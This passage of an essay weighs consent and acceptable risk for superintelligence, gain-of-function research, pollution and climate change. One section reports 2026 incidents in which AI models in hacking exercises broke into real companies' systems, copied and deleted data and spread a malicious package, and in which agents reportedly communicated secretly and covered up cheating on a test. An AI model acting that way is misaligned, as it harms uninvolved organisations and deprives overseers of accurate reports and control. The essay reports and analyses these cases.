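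So consent by residence comes in degrees, and it is strongest where cities are close together and have different rules. But those differences can also endanger other road users, who have not accepted the risk. *Drunk Driving After the Passage of Smoking Bans in Bars* (Adams and Cotti, 2008) found that fatal crashes involving alcohol rose after American bans. Its evidence suggests that some smokers drove further to drink where they could still smoke, sometimes across a local border.

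People effectively can't move away from a worldwide risk. Yudkowsky remarks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that nobody could stay safe from a superintelligence by hiding in the woods. A Kenyan farmer can't vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI or move out of the company's reach, so his staying on Earth is no evidence that he has agreed to the risk.

### Whether enjoying the benefits counts

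Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told *Politico* in October that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied "we refuse to accept that", as HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports. Neither can answer for everyone. Altman thinks the bargain is good because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI, but that doesn't show that they have agreed to it. Bird was speaking for a state in which many people presumably use ChatGPT and are happy with it.

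Altman also ruled out accepting "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether companies like Altman's are taking such a risk, and less about whether it would be acceptable.

A more ambitious argument is that people accept a technology's risks by enjoying its benefits. On this view, a man who flies to see his grandchildren can hardly complain that planes pass over his house. The argument is persuasive when people take roughly the same risks with each other's lives, as drivers do. It is much less persuasive for superintelligence, which a few companies are trying to build. Superintelligence would endanger even people who have never used a computer, and refusing its benefits would not protect them. Even a keen user of ChatGPT has accepted only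 the risks of today's product, not those of whatever OpenAI builds in five years.

People can also use a technology without approving of it. In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 American adults, reported by TechSpot, 27 percent had never used AI tools, down from 33 percent in April 2025, while opinions of AI had become more negative. Some respondents presumably use AI because their employers or competitors do.

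### One person who says no

If enjoying the benefits of an activity isn't consent to its risks, a strict believer in consent may conclude that a risk to everyone requires everyone's agreement. A single person could then stop nearly anything, including electricity, aircraft and vaccines, which have all put some unwilling people in danger.

Such a veto isn't neutral, either. If the hermit blocks a technology that would have cured a disease, the patients have not agreed to his decision. A rule that requires unanimous consent before anyone may build something gives the victory to whoever objects, while a rule that requires unanimous consent before anyone may ban it gives the victory to whoever wants to build. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed the danger of the second rule in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each of several people can act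 alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Suppose that a project would be fatal and that each of 20 laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Now suppose the project is safe, but each of 20 people can veto it and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it fatal. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is also 64 percent. In both cases, one mistaken person probably decides for everyone, although a safe project that is blocked can be tried again later.

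Some philosophers avoid the veto by asking what people would agree to if they were well informed and weren't holding out for money, which removes the hermit and the blackmailer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A man who would have sold his painting for $100 last Monday isn't bound to sell it at that price today. Hypothetical consent may help people judge whether a rule is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone has accepted a risk.

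### What polls add

Many Americans are uneasy about AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, according to OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 42 percent expect AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17 percent positively.

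These figures don't show that Americans as individuals have refused the risk. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want it, just as a passenger can want his taxi driver to slow down without wanting to get out. The 8 percent who want faster progress come to more than 20 million adults, and their neighbours' opinions don't cancel their willingness to take the risk. If 64 percent had instead welcomed the current pace, that wouldn't bind the rest either. A majority can give a government a democratic reason to act, but Nozick and Rothbard would deny that it can consent for anyone else. The polls also covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people whom a superintelligence would put at risk.

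The polls weaken any claim that people have quietly agreed to leave the matter to the developers. Only 5 percent in the Quinnipiac poll thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, as OODA Loop notes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Human control is perhaps the nearest thing in the polls to a condition for accepting the technology, and it is close to the limit that Altman set himself.

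### Evidence that would settle each case

OpenAI could test whether ChatGPT's adult customers know what they are accepting by giving half of its new adult users a plain account of every serious danger it knows about. If those users used ChatGPT as much as the other half, ignorance of the dangers probably made little difference. If many of them left, many of the others had not really agreed to the risk. For children, a court would need to see a record of what OpenAI told the parents and whether they consented.

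Pay records would help show whether bar staff have accepted the risk from smoke. If people who could work in clean air regularly choose smoky bars for higher wages, Lambert is largely right about them. If smoky bars pay no more, or if staff leave as soon as a smoke-free job opens, the reply that workers have few alternatives is stronger. A city could learn something similar about its residents by offering to pay the moving costs of anyone who objects to a local danger, though the money wouldn't make up for moving away from family.

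No comparable test could show that everyone has consented to a worldwide risk, because one sincere refusal is enough to disprove it, and many people have refused publicly. Better information might change how many object, but it would hardly bring the number to zero. People who want to build superintelligence therefore have to justify imposing the risk on those who refuse it, as people who want to ban it have to justify the ban to those who would gladly accept the risk.

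## How probable a harm must be before it may be forbidden

Anyone who imposes a risk on people who refuse it, or who forbids the risk by force, has to say how likely the harm is. Nozick doubted that any single probability could separate the risks that may be forbidden from those that may not. But a legislature or court that wants to stop a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt must use some test, and the usual tests disagree most when the harm is very unlikely but would be enormous.

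### Four tests for a very small chance

A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive would cause 8,000 deaths on average. A town's fireworks display with a one-in-500 chance of killing one of its 100,000 residents would cause an average of 0.002 deaths.

Rothbard's test allows both, because nobody has begun an attack. A fixed threshold depends only on the probability that somebody will die, and might forbid anything above one in 1,000. A test of expected harm multiplies that probability by the number of deaths, and might forbid anything with more than one expected death. Another test compares the danger to each person with dangers that people already impose on each other. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly one in 7,000, so this test might forbid a project that adds more than that to anyone's risk.

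| Test | Fireworks | Project that might kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Overt act | allow | allow |
| Probability above 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500, forbid | 1 in 1,000,000, allow |
| More than one expected death | 0.002, allow | 8,000, forbid |
| Individual risk above 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 50 million, allow | 1 in 1,000,000, allow |

The fixed threshold stops the fireworks and allows a project that might end humanity, because it ignores how many people would die.

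The comparison with traffic makes the project look harmless, since the average person runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the roads every two and a half days. But road deaths happen separately, and the survivors can lower the speed limit. The test also considers each project by itself. If 1,000 such projects ran every year for a century, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

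A test based on expected harm has the opposite weakness. A one-in-eight-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to one expected death, and nobody could prove that a new technology is safer than that. The test also needs to count benefits, or it would forbid a vaccine that kills two people and saves a million. But a test that counts benefits would allow a project that saves 10,000 lives on average to risk everyone else's, which a believer in natural rights would not accept.

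### Making pathogens spread more easily

Some virologists have altered bird flu so that it spreads through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. The people in the laboratory have accepted a risk of infection, but one of them could carry a new virus home and start an outbreak that reaches every country. Scientific American also contrasts the few workers who have always faced risks in scientific research with the whole world's population.

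Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger by multiplying a few numbers. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. Models put the chance that such an infection would spread worldwide at between 5 and 60 percent. Together these give

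0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of humanity, and the two epidemiologists assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of those infected would die. With the figures corrected in their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015), a pandemic would kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people, so the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. Each person's added risk of death is between one in 3.5 million and one in 4,400. The research passes the comparison with traffic at the low end of that range but fails it at the high end.

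Ron Fouchier, who runs such experiments in Rotterdam, gave an estimate at least three million times lower in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus, and put the rate at less than one per 70,000 worker-years. He assumed that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs reduce it tenfold, and that vaccines and antiviral drugs reduce it about fourteenfold more. He then divided the 5 to 60 percent chance of onward spread by 100 for vaccination and treatment, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. For a laboratory with ten workers, he expected an infection that spreads further much less than once in 33 billion years.

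Most of the gap comes from Fouchier's safety factors. In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called his factors of 10 for precautions and 100 for quarantine arbitrary, because no data supported them. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They also objected to taking the absence of reported cases as proof that the rate was low. If no case occurs in N years of observation, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15 percent, hardly lower than their starting rate.

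Their best argument is that some mistakes make the safeguards irrelevant. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Fouchier's cabinets can't protect people in another building who unknowingly receive such material. Later evidence supports this. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports that, across 1,126 laboratory incidents, failure to fully inactivate a pathogen before handling it was among the causes most often associated with outbreaks.

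The same researchers counted only 148 outbreaks and 81 deaths between 1900 and 2025. That record can still be consistent with an expected toll of thousands per laboratory-year if nearly all of the expected deaths come from one rare pandemic that has not yet happened. The record may also be incomplete. According to the book chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the leading explanations for the 1977 flu pandemic are a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial that went wrong. The chapter also reports that most experts in a 2024 study thought COVID-19 probably had a natural origin, while about a fifth thought some other origin more likely than not.

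Lipsitch and Inglesby probably show that Fouchier's figure is much too low, but their own range is very wide. They acknowledged that better containment, or a virus less deadly than they assumed, could lower the risk. Fouchier may be right that strains adapted to ferrets would spread poorly among people. But if so, as Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out, the experiments are also a poor guide to which natural strains threaten people, and there is much less reason to do them.

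Fouchier also compared the laboratory's risk with the natural rate of flu pandemics, which is about one every 30 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that it would take between 33 and 333 laboratories to match that rate. A libertarian has a reason to reject the comparison altogether, because nobody imposes a natural pandemic on anyone, and the fact that a harm sometimes occurs naturally doesn't entitle people to cause more of it.

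Small risks also add up across laboratories, as they did across Rabinowitz's factories. If 40 laboratories each had a 0.05 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18 percent, although each laboratory would stay under a yearly limit of one in 1,000. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, reported that 22 virologists wanted to extend the work to another deadly bird flu, and that there were no international rules for deciding whether they should.

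### What Washington has done about it

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 ended American funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China. It also required health officials to suspend existing projects until the government had a new policy, according to Reason (2025). The U.S. Government issued that policy in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and requires a single independent body to review proposals that might fall into that category. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

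The policy sets no numerical limit. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist vaccines. It covers experiments that seek one of these outcomes, achieve one, or have a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. An experiment has the "potential" for such an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. This is the probability that the experiment will produce the outcome, not that the pathogen will escape, so Fouchier's airtight cabinets would not reduce it. The policy's approach is close to Nozick's suggestion that a better theory might sort risky acts by some feature other than their probability of harm.

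The vague wording gives officials wide discretion. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". One critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican with libertarian leanings, wants Congress to pass his Risky Research Review Act, which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to oversee federal funding for high-risk research. The board would get $30 million a year, and researchers who defied it could lose their funding (BillTrack50, 2025). A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). The bill reached the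 Senate calendar that September, the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Projects that officials have flagged as possibly dangerous remain on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the pause will last until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The deadlines for this fell in October and November 2026.

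Paul can support all this without deciding how much risk justifies force, because both the policy and his bill control what the government pays for. Even someone who thinks taxation is robbery is unlikely to object when the state stops funding the creation of new viruses. A private company that does the same experiment with its own money is a harder case. The July policy requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to report such work, but only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. It acknowledges that stopping all of this research would take a new statute. A libertarian who wanted that statute would have to choose one of the tests.

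### How far the forecasts for AI differ

Estimates for pathogens start from recorded infections. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record to draw on, so they vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, is at the high end, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI 2026). Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while the superforecasters' older estimate was 0.38 percent before 2100.

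These forecasts are about different events. MIRI's applies only if somebody builds the system. A person who accepts a 60 percent chance of catastrophe if it is built, but only a 50 percent chance that anyone will build it within ten years, would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 30 percent. "Catastrophe" may also include disasters that leave many people alive.

Under a test of expected harm, even the low estimate is extremely serious. With eight billion people at risk, a 10 percent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.38 percent chance means about 30 million. The second figure is still 3,800 times the expected deaths from the one-in-a-million project. People who reject restrictions on AI must therefore argue that the true risk is much lower than the superforecasters thought, that the benefits are larger, or that such numbers are too unreliable to act on.

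Breakthrough Journal takes the last view. Its writers, who have long criticised environmental predictions of doom, say they have no special expertise in AI, but they want forecasters to show the path to disaster and the assumptions behind each figure. They doubt the RAND Corporation's 2025 study of extinction, which Vermeer worked on. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, but thought an AI might secretly make enough powerful greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could take over industry to make the gas couldn't build more warheads.

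They also think extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. That is sensible, but it doesn't necessarily lead to less regulation, since a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a billion people is still a million expected deaths.

An article in Persuasion argues that AI could also save humanity, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses or helping to deflect an asteroid. A test of expected harm should count these benefits. If AI adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction but removes two points of other risk, banning it makes people less safe. But the comparison depends on timing. Asteroids large enough to kill everyone are so rare that waiting ten years for safer AI would add almost nothing to that danger, but a dangerous engineered virus might emerge during the wait.

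The forecasters' backgrounds don't show who is right. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to spend their careers on its safety, so their average forecast would be high even if the danger were small. People who build AI know the systems best, but they stand to make money from them and so have a reason to understate the danger, although some critics suspect that their warnings also help their business. The superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

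### The break-ins of 2026

AI models have already harmed bystanders. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises in what they were told was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

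Anthropic at first attributed the incidents largely to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, it took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

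Other companies had similar trouble. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. The configuration error does not fully explain even Anthropic's case. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

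The organisations that the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. Even Rothbard's rules would seem to give them a claim, since somebody's software had invaded their property.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. The models also lacked the safeguards the company puts on its products. The Hugging Face case is more worrying in one respect, because *Breakthrough Journal* describes OpenAI's agents as communicating secretly and covering up their cheating. But those agents were still trying to pass a test, even if they did so by theft.

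The incidents should nevertheless change some people's forecasts. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent before the break-ins, and thinks such break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, their forecast should rise to about 2 percent. If they think the break-ins are equally likely in both worlds, it should stay at 1 percent. Much of the argument since the summer has been about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

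### Dangers that somebody has made up

If a possible harm to strangers is enough to justify force, anyone who dislikes a liberty can invent a harm to justify restricting it. Suppose a censor claims that a certain novel has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a war that kills all eight billion people. That is eight expected deaths, and no publisher could prove the chance is smaller.

One answer is that anyone can counter an invented danger by inventing an opposite one. Somebody else can claim that banning the novel has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting the war, and since neither claim has any evidence, the two cancel out. There is some evidence for the danger Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate. Laboratory workers have caught diseases at work, and new flu strains have spread around the world, though nobody has clearly seen the whole sequence begin with an engineered virus. The evidence for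 danger from superintelligence is weaker than for the virus but stronger than for the novel. Models have already broken into systems without permission, but none has defeated a determined human effort to stop it, let alone killed everyone.

The evidence needed should also depend on how heavy a burden the restriction imposes. If a restriction imposes a burden C and would prevent damage D, it is worth having when the probability of the damage is greater than C/D. If it costs a company $1 million to keep its hacking tests properly isolated from the internet, and a serious break-in would do $100 million in damage, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough to justify requiring isolation. The record of 2026 easily supports a probability that high. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would cost far more money and take away far more liberty, so a few break-ins can't justify it alone. This gives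 the libertarian some protection against invented dangers, because a censor with weak evidence can justify only very mild measures. But when D is the loss of the whole human race, C/D becomes tiny again, and the argument depends entirely on how good the evidence is.

### Who should judge, and by what evidence

Courts are one possible safeguard, because they make the accuser present evidence and let the accused answer it. They can keep a high standard of proof when judging risk. A judge could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a laboratory creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, without requiring proof that the pandemic will happen. But this works only where experts can establish the risk reliably. Fouchier and his critics used the same infection reports, yet their risk estimates differed by a factor of millions, so a judge would probably have to choose which assumptions to believe.

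*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a post on a libertarian blog, recommends prediction markets and liability insurance as an alternative to central control. Prediction markets might be harder to influence than a panel of officials, but they have a problem with extinction. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone will have a price close to zero whatever traders believe, because nobody will be there to collect. A sceptic could instead pay a pessimist $100 now and get $150 back in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, the pessimist gains from this if he puts the chance of extinction above one third. However, the terms people accept depend on how badly they want money now as well as on their beliefs. Markets can do better with smaller events, such as whether another model will break out of a test by next summer, although traders may be good at predicting those and bad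 at predicting extinction.

A third safeguard is the burden of proof. Rothbard put it on whoever uses force, which would let Fouchier continue until somebody disproved his safety factors. If Fouchier had to prove that his laboratory was safe, those factors would not be enough, because he had no data for the largest of them. A compromise would first require the regulator to show a plausible path to disaster, with evidence for as many steps as possible, and then require the developer to show that the remaining risk is low. Both sides would need assessors with no stake in the answer, as Lipsitch and Inglesby recommended, but most experts in a small field have a stake in it.

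Experience alone can't meet either burden when the acceptable risk is very small. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, showing that a laboratory's yearly risk is below one in a million would take about three million laboratory-years without an accident. So the laboratory must rely on calculations, which can be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) describes a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

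A very low estimate is therefore only as good as the reasoning behind it. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that Fouchier's calculation is sound, but thinks that if it isn't, the risk is 0.01 percent a year. The 1 percent doubt contributes

1% × 0.01% = 1 in 1,000,000,

which is more than 30,000 times the risk that Fouchier calculated.

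## How harms across borders have been handled before

Governments have often had to act on uncertain estimates, and sometimes to agree with other governments on how to act. The third tier of Yudkowsky's rule assumes that such agreements can deal with harms that reach people abroad. Four precedents give some idea of when such agreements work: smoke from a Canadian smelter, the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear weapons.

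### Smoke from Trail

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stands in a gorge on the Columbia River about seven miles from the American border. By 1930 it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, and the wind carried the fumes to farms and forests in Washington State. According to the tribunal decisions in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), a farmer made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its smoke was doing damage, and paid a number of landowners. In 1928 residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's written consent, and private settlements stopped.

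In Canada the company had dealt with such complaints by buying the land or a "smoke easement", the owner's permission to let smoke drift over it. According to *The Trail Smelter Case Re-examined* (van de Kerkhof, 2011), it could not buy the American farms because a 1921 Washington law barred foreigners from owning land. A local subsidiary would probably not have helped, since the state constitution's ban also covered companies whose stock belonged mostly to foreigners, according to a Supreme Court case on FindLaw. The tribunal heard the argument that the company could acquire neither land nor easements in Washington, but declined to rule on it.

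An American smelter in nearby Northport had bought easements from 16 landowners before 1908 and from 34 more between 1916 and 1921, covering nearly 7,900 acres in all. Libertarians can fairly point out that a private solution had worked in the same valley and that a law against foreigners hindered it. But most of the farmers turned down the company's cash offers, so some might also have refused to sell.

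Neither country's courts would hear the farmers' case, and in 1927 the American government took it up with Canada. A joint commission put the damage before 1932 at $350,000. The two governments accepted that figure in 1935 and set up a tribunal to deal with later damage. Murray's *The Trail Smelter Case* calls this the first air pollution case to come before an international tribunal.

In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. It gave nothing to businesses whose customers had become poorer, because it considered that loss too indirect. In 1941 it found no proof of any damage since October 1937, but it still put the smelter under permanent controls to prevent future damage. The company had already begun turning sulphur into acid and fertiliser. Its emissions fell from about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month in 1930 to 4,750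 in early 1937, although the Depression had also reduced them for a time.

Lawyers still quote the 1941 decision's rule that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that injures people or property in another state by fumes. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Clear and convincing evidence is more proof than an ordinary civil court requires, but less than Rothbard required. Rothbard would also have given the smelter a right to keep making as much smoke as it did before each farmer arrived, and he would presumably have wanted the company, rather than Canada, to be liable for the damage.

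The tribunal also discussed a Swiss case about risk. A shooting range in one canton endangered people in the next, and a federal court stopped the shooting. After the first canton planned improvements, the court let it resume even though some danger remained, because a range near a border did not have to be safer than one in the interior. The ruling gives one answer to Nozick's question about where to draw the line, which is that a country may expose foreigners only to risks that it accepts for its own people. This rule is sensible for shooting ranges, but it doesn't protect foreigners from a government that is willing to expose its own citizens to serious risks too.

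Requiring clear proof could also leave harm without a remedy. The United States had complained that the smelter was dumping slag in the river, but it offered the tribunal no evidence of damage. Millions of tons of slag containing mercury and other heavy metals eventually settled downstream. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. law applies* reports that two members of the Colville Confederated Tribes sued over the slag in 2004, and that an American appeals court allowed the suit to go ahead.

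### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and don't burn. Their stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Everyone was exposed, including people who had never used products containing CFCs, and no patient could have shown whose emissions had caused their cancer.

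The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before researchers announced measurements from Antarctic flights that firmly tied the hole to chlorine. A court that insisted on the Trail standard of proof might well have told them to wait. But the original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and governments strengthened this to a phase-out as the evidence grew.

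The treaty also used trade restrictions to penalize countries that did not join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting CFCs to them. They also had to refuse non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that kept to the treaty's limits were exempt. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once the large markets had joined, these measures gave the remaining countries a strong reason to follow. Since 1990 richer members have also paid poorer members' costs of switching. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which $360 million is new money, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

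That fund resembles Nozick's rule that people who benefit from a ban should compensate those it disadvantages. The trade measures are harder for a libertarian to accept, because they stop a willing buyer from dealing with a willing foreign seller. The best defence of them is that if CFCs injure strangers, the sale doesn't concern only the buyer and seller.

Every country has ratified the treaty, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of the substances it was meant to eliminate. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the most important, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 45,000 around 2020. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. American government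 scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade, but long-term* (2026). The full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year.

The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single season is weak evidence of a trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

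Market-oriented critics objected to the treaty's cost and the motives behind it. Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute estimated in *The High Cost of Cool* (1994) that the phase-out would cost Americans between $45 billion and $99 billion over a decade. The Environmental Protection Agency had put the American cost at $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion. Most of those benefits were skin cancer deaths avoided far in the future, so the figure is very uncertain, but even a thirtieth of it would exceed Lieberman's upper estimate of the cost.

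Daniel McInnis argued in *Ozone Layers and Oligopoly Profits* (1992) that the Montreal Protocol limited the supply of CFCs to benefit the companies that made them, much as a cartel would. He had a point, since DuPont, the largest producer, supported controls and was well placed to sell the substitutes. Joe Lonsdale now makes a similar complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company can profit from a ban even when the banned product is dangerous.

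Other libertarians came to accept the treaty or never opposed it. Ronald Bailey, who later became *Reason*'s science correspondent, mocked environmental alarms in *Eco-Scam* (1993) but concluded that phasing out CFCs made sense. The title of a more recent item from the Cato Institute's Human Progress project, *the ozone hole is steadily shrinking because of global efforts*, implicitly credits government cooperation for the recovery.

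Enforcing the treaty has depended on monitoring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it soon stopped. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 percent of these chemicals leak out, compared with the 0.5 percent assumed in earlier projections, and that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Future violations may be harder to detect because the global monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In Kigali,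 governments could not agree on how to set up new stations.

### Climate change

Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas warms the whole planet, and people in low-lying countries such as Bangladesh face some of the worst flooding, although they have burned very little fuel. Governments agreed on a framework treaty in 1992, set binding targets for rich countries at Kyoto in 1997, and in Paris in 2015 let each country choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. The United States never ratified the Kyoto agreement, and in January 2026 it left the Paris agreement for the second time. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have come down since Paris, partly because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper.

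Jonathan Adler, a law professor who favours markets and property rights, thinks most libertarians have been inconsistent about property rights when the harm comes from climate change. In *Taking Property Rights Seriously* (2009), he observes that they usually object when a government lets one person damage another's land for the general good, but oppose cutting emissions on the grounds that it would cost more than it saves. Suppose warming adds $200 million to harvests in Canada and floods $50 million worth of farmland in Bangladesh. The world is $150 million richer, but the Bangladeshi farmers have lost their land to other people's emissions. Adler argues that respect for property requires action even if warming benefits the world as a whole.

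Indur Goklany gave the opposing view in *What to Do about Climate Change* (2008), written for the Cato Institute. He calculated that halting warming would reduce deaths from hunger, malaria and coastal flooding in 2085 by 4 to 10 percent, while measures aimed directly at those problems would reduce those deaths by 50 to 75 percent and cost far less. If he is right, governments would save more people by spending the money on mosquito nets and sea walls. But this doesn't answer Adler, because a factory owner who floods his neighbour's field still owes his neighbour compensation, even if he gives to a malaria charity. Goklany's proposal would come closer to answering Adler if emitters paid for the sea walls of the people they endanger.

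The economist Graham Dawson wanted to keep both property rights and a small state. In *Free Markets, Property Rights and Climate Change* (2011), he proposed replacing carbon taxes and emissions trading with lawsuits by people who suffer damage. His proposal has the same problem that Caplan found in Rothbard's rules, but with billions of emitters instead of a million. Adler's principle is sounder than Dawson's remedy. It gives governments a reason to act, but it doesn't specify how much each should do.

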